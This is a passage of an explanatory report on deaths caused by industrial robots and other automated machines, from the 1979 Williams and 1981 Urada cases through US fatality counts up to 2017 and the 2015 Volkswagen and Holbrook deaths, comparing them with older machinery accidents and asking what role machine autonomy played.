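# Deaths caused by autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, and how they compare with earlier industrial machine accidents

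## What counts as a robot, and what autonomy means

This report covers deaths caused by machines that run wholly or partly under their own control, including factory robots, computer-controlled radiation machines, airliners, automated cars, air-defence missiles and armed drones. The earliest recorded deaths happened in factories around 1979, although writers disagree about which death was the first caused by a robot.

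Many of the factory deaths happened because a heavy part moved while somebody was in the way, and they resemble much older accidents with presses, belts and boilers. In some later cases, software selected the fatal action from several options. Those deaths are clearly relevant to AI safety, the study of how AI systems come to do harm and how people can prevent it. The relevance of a welding arm that crushes a mechanic is less obvious, and depends partly on what "robot" and "autonomy" mean. Engineers, regulators and armies define these words differently.

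### How an ordinary machine kills

An ordinary machine accident requires a source of energy, a person within reach of it, and a missing or inadequate safeguard between them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007) divides dangerous moving parts into three groups: the point where the machine does its work; the belts, shafts and gears that carry power to that point; and all other moving parts. In a power press, the ram comes down where the operator feeds in sheet metal by hand. A belt and pulley can draw in a sleeve or finger where they meet. Workers get even closer to these parts when they clear jams, clean the machine or adjust it. Switching a machine off does not always make it safe because, as the Texas Department of Insurance explains in its guidance on hazardous energy, equipment can hold energy after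 someone has isolated its power source. For example, a raised ram can fall, and a boiler stays under pressure after the fire is out.

In the cotton mills of Victorian Britain, a steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and straps carried the motion down to the machines. In November 1854, a strap at an Oldham mill caught a 22-year-old man's foot, wrapped around the shaft and dragged him up, fracturing his skull. A few weeks later, according to the factory inspector Leonard Horner, a strap dragged a 29-year-old man up to an unfenced shaft ten or eleven feet above the floor, and the shaft beat his head against the ceiling until someone stopped the engine. Magistrates dismissed the first prosecution; three of the five magistrates owned unfenced machinery. In the second, magistrates fined the mill owner £10, the lowest penalty available.

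The law already forbade such shafts. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes the Factories Act of 1844 as in effect Britain's first health and safety act. The Act required owners to fence dangerous machinery and made failure to do so a crime. Mill owners objected that shafts so high up could not hurt anyone and that casing them would be ruinously expensive. For a time the government accepted cheaper measures such as strap hooks, which few owners installed. In January 1855 it told its inspectors to enforce fencing without waiting for an accident.

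Guarding has since become more elaborate. An interlock stops the machine when someone opens the gate in the fence. A two-hand control makes a press operator push two buttons at once, so that neither hand can be under the ram. Guards often have to come off for maintenance, so workers use a procedure called lockout. They cut the power, release any remaining energy and lock the switch so that nobody can restart the machine. The American union United Auto Workers attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995, or a fifth, to failures in this kind of procedure.

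A good enough fence or lock protects a worker whether a timer, a short circuit or a sophisticated program sets the machine in motion.

### Joints and reach

At first sight, robots added more ways to move. A mechanism's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. The ram of a press has one, up and down. A typical factory arm has six, one for each powered joint. It turns at the base, bends at the shoulder and elbow, and has three more joints towards the wrist. *Robot Dos and Don'ts* (Weber, 2005) matches the six to three directions in space (X, Y and Z) and three ways of turning (yaw, pitch and roll). With all six, an arm can bring a tool to a point and hold it at the required angle.

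Strictly, the six degrees of freedom belong to the object that the arm carries. An arm with seven joints can hold a tool in one place while its elbow shifts, but the tool can still move in only six independent ways. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), advises against using "degrees of freedom" to describe a robot's motion because people confuse the term with the number of axes, but people still commonly use it that way.

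In a 1987 instruction, OSHA defined a robot's work envelope as the volume swept by all the movements it could be programmed to make. An arm that could reach two metres in every direction would have a spherical envelope of 4/3 × π × 2³, or about 33.5 cubic metres, but would use only part of it on any given job. ISO's draft distinguishes the maximum space from the restricted space, which limiting devices leave open, and the operating space, which the current program uses. A worker who has watched an arm for an hour has seen at most its operating space, and the arm may be able to reach further.

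OSHA emphasizes this reach in its technical manual, saying that robots differ from other machines because they make fast or powerful movements through a large volume beyond their base. OSHA adds that the motion is predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but that complex programs contain rare movements that take people by surprise. A robot can surprise someone this way without making any decision, for example when its program swings the arm to the rear on only one cycle in fifty.

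Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, of the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), took a similar view in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). They wrote that robots posed hazards that machinery in general did not, because the arms carried large amounts of kinetic energy, moved automatically and had no protective casing, and they did not list choice among the reasons.

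### Automatic and autonomous

A thermostat, a machine on a timer and a car that brakes for itself all act without an operator. A stamping machine set to cycle every ten seconds will do so whether a sheet of metal, a hand or nothing is under the stamp. It is an automatic machine because it can follow only one sequence.

A thermostat senses the temperature around it and turns the heating on below, say, 19 degrees and off above that. In a minimal sense, it chooses between two actions. "Choice" here means only that a machine has more than one action available and its own processing of what it senses determines which one follows. It does not imply will or understanding. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, nonetheless class the mechanical thermostat with the toaster as automatic, because its response to its surroundings is so simple.

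The car's braking rule may be almost as simple as the thermostat's. The car divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes if that time falls below a threshold. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, the time is two seconds. The harder task, which comes first, is to determine from camera or radar signals whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, a parked van or a shadow, and whether it is about to move into the car's path. The car can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake for a shadow, and a designer who makes it brake more readily for doubtful shapes will reduce the first error but increase the second.

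Decision-making autonomy is the capacity to select among actions based on what the machine senses, without a person making the selection. It comes in degrees, and a thermostat has very little of it. It also has little to do with freedom of movement. A car's automatic braking system, for example, can vary only how hard it presses the brakes.

Some industries define their terms differently. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a standard for road vehicles, classifies systems by how much of the driving they perform on a sustained basis. It excludes momentary safety interventions from "driving automation" because they don't change the driver's role. A car could therefore select whether to brake when lives are at stake and still have no driving automation under this standard.

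### Rival definitions of a robot

Sanderson and colleagues quoted the Robot Institute of America's definition of a robot as a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator" for moving material, parts, tools or devices through variable programmed motions. A manipulator is essentially an arm, and the definition does not mention autonomy. Thirty-five years later, AIHA's *Updated Information on Robot System Safety Published in OSHA Manual* (2021), a notice from an association of workplace health specialists, quoted OSHA describing industrial robots in nearly the same terms.

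The current international standard requires a robot to have some autonomy. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. The 2025 draft keeps both definitions. A driverless car meets the international definition but not the American one, because it has no arm. A remotely operated arm of the kind bomb-disposal teams use meets the American definition if it is reprogrammable, but ISO calls it a "robotic device" because a person chooses its actions.

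ISO does not specify how much autonomy "a degree" is, but suggests judging it by the quality of the machine's decision-making and its independence from humans. Its separate entry for industrial robots requires automatic control, reprogrammability and at least three axes, but does not mention autonomy. The two entries are consistent only if very little autonomy is enough, so that a welding arm that senses only its own joint angles still qualifies as a robot. Classifying a death as involving a robot in ISO's sense therefore establishes almost nothing about whether the machine chose its actions.

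The AI standard ISO/IEC 22989 uses a much stricter definition. According to *Autonomous systems*, an explainer from bidt, a German research institute for digital technology, the standard reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. No factory arm would meet that definition, and a car whose passenger has told it where to go probably wouldn't either.

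Layne (2023), writing for NIOSH in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, acknowledged that no succinct or unambiguous definition of a robot exists. The agency describes robots as machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, from driving cars to surgery, but a washing machine would also fit that description. The official codes for fatal injuries had no category for robots, so Layne searched the written accounts of accidents for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" and then read through the results. Any count made this way depends on the words used by the people who filled in the forms.

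### Human control and the source of the rule

A person may still supervise a machine that can select its own actions. Scharre and Horowitz set out the usual terms for the levels of supervision. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it has started.

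Human-on-the-loop supervision protects people only if the supervisor can notice a problem, decide what to do and act, and the machine can stop, all before the harm occurs. If those steps take three seconds and the machine needs two to reach someone, the supervisor cannot prevent the harm. A definition of autonomy can leave out whether the supervisor has enough time. The Pentagon's definition counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

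"Semi-autonomous" is used more loosely. Scharre and Horowitz apply it to machines that wait for human input. In ISO's draft, it describes a mode in which a program and a person steer at the same time and either may override the other, as when collision avoidance overrules a driver. More broadly, it covers any machine that shares control with a person who sets its goal, supervises it or can overrule it.

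Scharre and Horowitz also argue that human control, the machine's complexity and the task it performs vary independently. They compare a land mine with a toaster. Both are simple switches that work without human control once set, but only the mine is built to kill. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task.

Machines also differ in where their rules come from. A programmer may write a rule by hand, such as one that stops the machine when a gate opens, and an investigator can later read that line of code and see whether it was wrong. Learned behaviour comes from training, in which a procedure adjusts large numbers of numerical values until the system's outputs fit a body of examples. The reason such a system took one shape for a pedestrian and another for a shadow isn't written in any line of code. A machine can learn without having much autonomy,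 as with a thermostat that learns a household's habits but controls only the heating. Autonomy doesn't require learning either, since a missile battery can select a target using only handwritten rules.

### The claim and the four questions

The claim being tested is that a machine's decision-making autonomy, not its range of motion, makes a death an AI-safety case. The comparison of the factory arm with the car supports this claim. Six joints and a long reach make an arm more dangerous to stand beside, but an arm that runs a fixed path would have made the same movement in an empty room. The land mine is a difficult case for the claim because it kills with nobody in control and hardly any decision. The dividing line may instead be learning, in which case a machine that chooses by written rules belongs with the older machinery.

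Such deaths could differ in kind from those in the mills in their cause, in how they can be prevented, or in who is responsible. The cause could be a machine that misread a scene and chose the wrong action, whereas formerly a person strayed into a motion that the machine was going to make anyway. Layne holds that guarded cells, complete power shutdown and lockout remain the most effective protection against traditional industrial robots, but nobody can fence off a car on a public road. Responsibility could also shift away from the employer. The 1844 Act required mill owners to fence machinery, and an 1897 Act, according to UK Parliament, gave injured workers limited compensation without their having to prove the employer at fault. Both Acts assume that an employer is in charge of the machine. A death with a new kind of cause could still fall under the old rules about who pays.

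Four questions help to separate these possibilities in each case:

1. What did the machine sense?
2. What could it choose, and did that choice cause the death?
3. Did someone write the rule it followed, or did the machine learn it?
4. Could a person have stopped it in time?

The shaft that killed the man in Horner's district sensed nothing and could only turn. It made no choices, so there was no rule for a person to write or for the machine to learn. Someone could stop the engine, but not in time to save him.

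## The first recorded robot deaths, 1979 to 1984

Robert Williams died in January 1979 when part of an automated storage system struck him at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Guinness World Records lists him as the first human killed by a robot. Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki factory in 1981, in what officials described as the first robot-related death reported in Japan. When a die-casting operator died in Michigan in 1984, officials described it as the first documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier.

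### Robert Williams

At the Flat Rock plant, a machine five storeys high stored castings on racks and retrieved them. One-ton carts ran through it on rubber wheels and used mechanical arms to lift castings on and off the shelves. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press story in the Michigan Daily, reports that Williams, 25, had climbed onto a rack on 25 January when a cart's arm hit him in the head.

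Accounts differ on why he was there. According to testimony at the trial, someone had asked him to climb up for parts because the machine seemed to be giving wrong counts of what was on its shelves. The family's lawyers also said the machine had been working too slowly, and most later retellings give only this reason. Sullivan (1987) wrote in the Michigan Court of Appeals judgment *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that Williams entered the third level to investigate a malfunction and that a "transfer vehicle" struck him from behind and crushed him. Sullivan also dated the death to 26 January. Popular versions often add that Williams lay in the rack for 30 minutes before anyone found him, but this detail is not in the 1983 news story or the appeal judgments.

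If the counts were wrong, faulty information from the machine helped send Williams into the rack. But none of these accounts describes the cart as choosing between courses of action or as able to detect a person. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed that the system had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

### The Litton lawsuit

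The family sued Litton Industries, whose Unit Handling Systems division had designed and built the storage system. They alleged that Litton had designed the system negligently and failed to warn of foreseeable dangers. In August 1983, a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded them $10 million. Paul Rosen, the family's lawyer, warned against returning to the industrial revolution's idea that "people are expendable". A Litton spokesman told reporters that the company's equipment "was not at fault".

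Levin (1989) wrote in the Michigan Supreme Court's judgment in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that the jury awarded $10 million and that Litton then "settled for less". In the settlement, Litton did not admit negligence or accept that the verdict was right. IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago* contradicts the judgment, reporting that the payout rose to $15 million in 1984.

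Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its employees on the system and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, and had done neither for Williams. Both appeal courts rejected the claim. Michigan's workers' compensation law protected Ford from ordinary damages for an employee's death, and a manufacturer sued for its own fault could not pass the cost to the employer unless the employer had expressly agreed to bear it. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the lockout was off. If it was, a procedure that factories already used for ordinary machinery could have saved Williams.

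Levin called the machine a "malfunctioning robotic machine" but did not describe the malfunction, which could have been the inventory error, the slow retrieval or a problem with the cart's movement.

### Kenji Urada and the Japanese cases

Urada, who was 37, died in July 1981 at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog's copy of a press report from the time, gives the local labour bureau's account. Urada had entered a prohibited area to repair the robot, and its arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine.

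Fujimori (藤森), in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a study funded by Japan's health ministry, writes that Urada was servicing equipment next to the robot when it unexpectedly resumed its normal operation, and that the arm pressed on his back and ruptured his organs. IFLScience reports instead that he leapt over a chain fence and switched the robot on by accident. A 1982 newspaper item, *Beware of robots!*, reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man, which may be a garbled version of the same accident.

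Sanderson and colleagues summarised four deaths in Japan, without names or dates:

- A repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine.
- A worker got across a conveyor to take away a faulty part, and the robot crushed him.
- A worker stepped between a robot and an industrial planer, then restarted the robot before he was clear of it.
- A worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach, and it pushed the colleague into the fixture that positioned the work.

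Three of these closely resemble accidents described in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the Japanese Labour Ministry's industrial safety institute. Instead of the planer, the note describes a shaving machine, a type that can finish gear teeth. The worker disconnected it from the robot, adjusted it by hand and switched the connection back on. The robot's arm, which had been idle behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine. This sounds like Urada's accident, but the repairman who climbed the fence also resembles Urada as later writers describe him, so two of the four summaries may refer to the same death.

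According to the note, the conveyor accident probably began when the worker, seeing that the robot was standing still, climbed up and lifted the defective part with both hands. This appears to have tripped a limit switch, a contact that signals when something has reached a set position, and the arm moved and pressed on his back. The switch's signal was the same whether a worker was clearing a fault or a part had arrived for collection.

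Kawaguchi and colleagues found that in all three accidents, people had casually entered the danger area while the robot was stationary, and it had then started unexpectedly. A robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off, and even a slow arm can trap a person who does not see it coming. Like OSHA, the researchers noted that a robot's danger zone extends well beyond the machine itself. They wrote that the danger was about the same whether a robot ran a fixed sequence or used sensors to select its actions.

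Workers often had reason to enter the robots' work areas. In a 1981 survey that the researchers cited, 28.7 per cent of robots averaged less than 100 hours between failures.

Urada's death led to new regulations. Japan had no safety rules specific to robots until 1983, when it required employers to fence off robots or protect workers in an equivalent way, and to train the people who programmed and inspected the machines. According to Fujimori, the general rules for machinery did not deal adequately with arm movements that were hard to predict or with malfunctions caused by electrical interference. The new rules covered even robots that ran a fixed sequence and made no decisions, but exempted those with motors of 80 watts or less and those whose arms only repeated a single simple motion.

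### The die-casting operator

The 1984 death is much better documented, because a team from NIOSH visited the factory a month later. The company, in Michigan, made parts by die casting, in which a machine forces molten metal into a mould. It had about 280 employees, and it had bought four robots in two years and was using two of them. Its staff had been working six days a week, sometimes seven.

The robot was a hydraulic Unimate, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. It took a casting out of the die-cast machine, dipped it in a tank to cool it and put it into a press that trimmed off the excess metal. The sequence had 27 programmed steps and lasted about a minute.

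A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's work envelope. It had a gate with an interlock, but left gaps of 32 inches (81 cm) between the gate and the die-cast machine and 19 inches (48 cm) between the far end of the rail and the trimming press. A steel "safety pole", four inches thick, stood inside to block the arm if it moved erratically.

The operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die casting. He had finished a week-long course on the robot on 1 July, and colleagues considered him one of the best at working with it. At about 1 p.m. on Saturday 21 July, he went over, through or around the rail while the robot was running, and nobody knows why. He had an air hose with him, and some colleagues thought he was clearing scrap metal from the floor. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) notes that another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold.

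As the robot turned, its back end pinned him against the pole. His body stalled the robot, but its controls kept driving it along the programmed path, so it kept pressing on his chest. The operator of the next machine could not see him but heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes. When the operator went to look, he found the man slumped but upright.

Colleagues tried to move the robot with its teach pendant, a hand-held control for programming it. After several failed attempts, somebody fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the man and began resuscitation. The fire brigade arrived about a minute later. The operator died in hospital five days later from brain damage caused by cardiac arrest. X-rays showed no broken bones and the coroner found no visible signs of crushing, but the sustained pressure had evidently been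 enough to stop his heart.

The robot sensed almost nothing about its surroundings. The interlock could detect that the gate was open, but NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) states that no other device for detecting people was working, so the system could not detect anyone who entered without using the gate.

The robot also had no alternative actions. It carried out the next step of its program and kept pushing when a body blocked the way. Sanderson and colleagues pointed out that software could have reversed the robot when it met an obstruction, and that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. The operator might have survived if the robot had been able to respond to what it touched, which would have required slightly more autonomy.

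A person had programmed the path. With a teach pendant, a programmer moves the arm to each position, and the robot stores the positions and repeats them. Despite the word "teach", the robot did not learn the path by training on data.

No one was watching, and nobody stopped the robot in time. It had already stalled when help came, so rescuers had to move it away from the worker. NIOSH later recommended that a second worker who could switch the robot off be present whenever someone had to enter its range.

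### The victim's behaviour and the factory's design

NIOSH's investigators concluded that the major factor in the death "may have been the behavior of the victim". His training had covered the danger of entering the robot's envelope while it was running, and colleagues had seen him inside before and warned him. CDC suggested that he had become overconfident. He had nicknamed the robot "Robby", and Sanderson and colleagues speculated that workers who personalise a robot might think more about teamwork with it than about safety. The nickname alone is weak evidence that he thought this way.

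The same investigators found serious faults in the layout. A person could walk through the larger gap in the rail without touching the interlocked gate. The company had added the pole as a safety measure, but it created the pinch point, and neither workers nor management had recognised the danger. The robot's back end was outside the area where its arm worked, and NIOSH thought the operator had assumed he was safe there.

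The victim broke a rule that would have protected him, but his colleagues knew he had broken it before, and the factory relied on that rule to keep people from going through a gap nearly a metre wide. Despite NIOSH's verdict on the victim, seven of the twelve recommendations in its 1984 alert concern equipment design, including barriers around free-standing posts and sensors that stop the robot when someone crosses the barrier. After the death, the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

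Sanderson and colleagues found five features that the Michigan death shared with the four in Japan:

- The victims had experience and training in working with robots.
- They entered the work envelope to correct a problem that they had noticed.
- They violated existing safety measures, deliberately or not.
- The robot struck them from behind.
- It pushed or crushed them against another piece of equipment.

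The authors acknowledged that five cases were few, but called the similarities striking. Some of these similarities fit the cases better than others. In Kawaguchi and colleagues' version of the welding accident, the victim had gone in to explain the robot to two colleagues, and the operator pressed the start button without checking where he was. The victim was not correcting a problem, and the operator's error set the robot moving. Being trapped against a fixed object is better supported, since it appears in most of the descriptions and also explains how a slow or stalled robot can kill.

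Other evidence from Japan suggests that machine faults played a larger role. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, an Associated Press story from 1987, quotes a Labour Ministry official who counted ten deaths in nine years. Six of the victims died when a robot moved unexpectedly, such as by turning left instead of right. In the Japanese investigations cited in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), faults in the control electronics caused more than half of robot accidents and human error caused less than a fifth. But in 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO) itself had blamed most robot mishaps on human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. These figures cover different sets of accidents, and an "unexpected" movement can be a malfunction or a part of the program the victim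 did not know about.

Whether the worker or the electronics was at fault matters less to the question of autonomy than it might seem, because a robot arm that swings the wrong way due to a faulty circuit has not made a decision either.

### Which death came first

CDC called the 1984 death the first documented case in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". Sanderson and colleagues called it the "first publicly documented" case. Neither publication mentions Williams, although newspapers had reported his family's $10 million verdict in 1983.

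NIOSH may have missed the case. It learned of the 1984 death because the county coroner reported it through a voluntary scheme for deaths involving products. The definition of a robot may also have contributed. Sanderson and colleagues used the Robot Institute of America's definition, which requires a robot to be "multi-functional". The Unimate clearly met it, since its owner could program the same arm for a different job. The carts at Flat Rock had arms, but they did one job, storing and retrieving castings, so they might not qualify. They would fit more easily under ISO's current definition, which has no such requirement. The Associated Press called the machine that killed Williams a "robot arm", while the Court of Appeals called it a transfer vehicle in a "robotic storage area".

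There may also have been earlier deaths. Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that Japanese accident reports had no established category for robots, so some of these accidents were probably counted among those involving general powered machinery. The Labour Ministry official's 1987 count of ten deaths covers nine years, back to about 1978, so one of them could have preceded Williams's, but the news story does not date them individually. The ILO Encyclopaedia dates the first fatal accidents with industrial robots to the early 1980s, which leaves out Williams's death.

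Williams is the earliest victim these sources name, but calling him the first depends on whether an automated storage system counts as a robot. Sanderson and colleagues ended their paper by calling on manufacturers, employers and government agencies to adopt a universal definition, because they did not think anyone could count such deaths reliably without one.

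## Robot deaths at work since 1992

Layne counted 41 workplace deaths involving robots in the United States from 1992 to 2017. In most of them, as in the earliest cases, a fixed robot moving under its own power struck or crushed someone who had come close to it, often to fix a problem.

### How Layne counted

Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states try to record every fatal injury at work. Officials draw on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents to write a short account of each death. Layne searched these accounts for keywords, including combinations such as "lifting arm" with "die cast". He could not search for brand names because the census leaves them out.

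He counted only deaths in which a robot had played a part. He excluded a death if the account mentioned a robot only because the victim normally worked with one. A fatal fall during a robot's repair would count, even if the robot never moved.

Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases, the account described the robot hitting the victim while moving under its own power. Manufacturing accounted for 32 deaths, including 12 in factories that made vehicles and other transport equipment. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the car industry is, had six deaths each. Robots that served die-casting and injection-moulding machines killed six people, and welding robots and forklifts killed four each.

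At least 24 of the victims died during maintenance. The specific task is recorded for 17 of them, and 12 of those 17 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These tasks are small interruptions to production, so people are tempted to leave the power on.

The number of deaths hardly changed. There were seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. The share recorded as involving maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the study to 16 of 22 in the second, but this may only reflect better record-keeping, because from 2011 the census gave officials much more space to describe each death. Layne treats his figures for maintenance as minimums.

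He also thinks he missed some deaths, because his search could have missed a case if an official wrote "manipulator" instead of "robot". The accounts are also unreliable about safeguards. Only ten mention a robot's cell, cage or protective curtain, and the other 31 leave it unclear whether the robot had no such barrier or the official didn't mention it.

### Why NIOSH once counted 61

NIOSH (2017) reported that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, when it announced a new research centre for workplace robots. Layne worked for the same institute and used the same census, but his total was a third lower, although his study covered two more years. He did not mention the earlier figure.

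The most likely explanation is that nobody had checked the 61 cases as closely. In the slides for a talk, *Robotics Research and Applications for Occupational Safety and Health*, Cheng (2019) wrote that NIOSH had "identified" the deaths "using keywords", and did not mention a manual review. A keyword search alone would have included accounts that contained the word "robot" but described another kind of accident. Different search terms could also have contributed.

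Cheng presented the 61 deaths under the heading "Traditional Robots Have a Good Safety Record", and noted that they made up less than 1 per cent of more than 190,000 deaths from workplace injuries. The share was about 0.03 per cent. Four years later, Carr (2023), in *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries*, used the same heading with Layne's figure of 41. Neither total is enough to support the heading, because even dangerous robots would cause few deaths if there were few of them.

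### Robots compared with other machines

*Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010* (Marsh and Fosbroke, 2015) reports 14,625 deaths involving machines of every kind in the same census over 19 years, or about 770 a year. Layne's 41 robot deaths in 26 years come to about 1.6 a year, so other machines seem to kill almost 500 times as many workers as robots do.

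Much of that difference comes from farms and building sites. Tractors alone accounted for 4,279 of the machine deaths, or 29 per cent, and forklifts for another 1,487. Comparing deaths in manufacturing alone is fairer, but Marsh and Fosbroke give figures by industry only from 2003.

| Deaths at work in the United States | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, all industries | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 |
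| All machines, all industries | 1992–2010 | 14,625 | 770 |
| Robots, manufacturing | 1992–2017 | 32 | 1.2 |
| All machines, manufacturing | 2003–2010 | 776 | 97 |
| Stationary machines, manufacturing | 2003–2010 | 494 | 62 |

In manufacturing, stationary machines killed about 50 times as many people a year as robots did. Some deaths probably appear in both studies, because officials had classified 29 of Layne's 41 cases under machinery.

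None of these figures measures the risk per machine. If a country had a million ordinary machines that killed 100 people a year and 10,000 robots that killed one, the ordinary machines would cause 100 times as many deaths, but the risk per machine would be the same. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many robots and other machines American factories had each year.

Calculating a risk per hour would require even more information. Marsh and Fosbroke calculate a rate of 0.6 deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, but they divide by the hours of the whole workforce, including people who never go near a machine. For a fenced robot, the relevant hours are those that somebody spends inside the fence. A robot could run for thousands of hours with nobody in reach and still be very dangerous during the few minutes when a mechanic is beside it.

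Deaths from stationary machines fell by 56 per cent between 1992 and 2010, while robot deaths stayed roughly level. But the number of robots was growing quickly. Layne cites about 50,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a similar trend, deaths per robot must have fallen.

### Counts since 2017

NIOSH has not replaced Layne's total. Its web page *Robotics in the Workplace* still relies on his study, as does *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026).

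*Accident Search Results*, a list of accidents that OSHA has investigated and recorded with the keyword "robot", offers a rough update. It contains 20 cases between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, but one victim died of natural causes. The other eight deaths average 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because these cases have not been checked a second time, as Layne's were. In one, a "wind-up machine" crushed a worker, and the robot may have had little to do with it. The robot's role is clearer in others, including those of a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot in 2022 and another crushed by a robot arm in 2024.

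In 2017, NIOSH expected deaths to increase as companies installed more industrial robots and introduced autonomous vehicles, powered exoskeletons and collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. The injury records show no such increase, but they end too early to test this prediction. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio, only one of which led to a death benefit. The annual number of claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020.

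Three-quarters of the claims were classified as involving collaborative work. This broad category includes applications such as welding and moving materials, and some of the claims predate the first safety standards for collaborative robots by years. The figure therefore doesn't show that robots designed to work beside people caused most of the injuries.

Mobile robots account for a larger share of recent serious injuries than of the deaths Layne counted. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 23 of them caused by mobile robots. Mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or fractured the head and torso.

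### Machines that start again

Layne's totals show that maintenance is dangerous. They don't show what set the robots moving, but NIOSH and its state partners have investigated a few deaths in enough detail to find out. In Nebraska in 1999, someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In Michigan in 2001, a worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for maintenance tools when the injection-moulding machine it served automatically began another cycle. In both cases, as in the Japanese conveyor accident two decades earlier, the machine was idle but could still be started by a signal when the victim came within its reach.

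The death at Volkswagen's factory in Baunatal, Germany, was also a start-up accident. On 29 June 2015, a young contractor was helping to set up a robot on a new production line for electric motors. He was inside the robot's production area when it started, gripped him and pressed him against a metal plate, according to The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015). Colleagues revived him, but he died in hospital.

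Two days later a Volkswagen spokesman told reporters that human error, not the robot, was probably to blame, according to DW's *Volkswagen* (2015). The company had an interest in that explanation, and the official investigation was still open when the trade newspaper Automobilwoche covered the case. Automobilwoche also noted that the robot was not one of the new generation Volkswagen was promoting. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm linked to AI, includes the death even though its classifiers noted that no AI was connected with the robot.

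It is unclear what made the robot start. If a colleague pressed a button, the accident resembles the Japanese welding death, in which the operator started a robot without checking where his colleague was. If a sensor signal started it, the robot may have responded to the contractor as it would have to a motor part. In either case, the robot need not have chosen between actions, although newspapers around the world wrote that it had "grabbed" him.

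### Wanda Holbrook

Eight days after the Baunatal accident, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a factory in Ionia, Michigan, that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Her husband sued, and federal judge Hala Jarbou described what probably happened in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

The assembly line had six zones separated by movable walls. During production the walls stayed partly lowered so that robots could pass parts over them. Robots in zone 130 placed the parts in fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then reached over the wall and removed the finished hitch. Technicians who needed to enter a zone pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the rest of the line kept working.

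On 7 July 2015 a hitch was sitting crooked in its fixture. The robot from zone 150 could not pull it out and stopped with its arm across the wall between zones 150 and 140, which kept the wall from rising. Holbrook entered zone 150 and saw the problem, but she needed to be in zone 140 to guide the robot by hand. She should have gone back out and used the door to zone 140. Instead she climbed over the wall. Zone 140 still had power, and the wall on its far side was still down.

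Sensors in the fixtures signalled to the line's computer whether there was room for another part. They could register a hitch as missing if it had shifted by just four millimetres. Jarbou wrote that, after Holbrook had moved the stuck robot out of the way, the sensors apparently registered the full fixture as empty. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there. The welding robots then tried to weld the new part and burned her face. A colleague found her shortly afterwards, too late to intervene.

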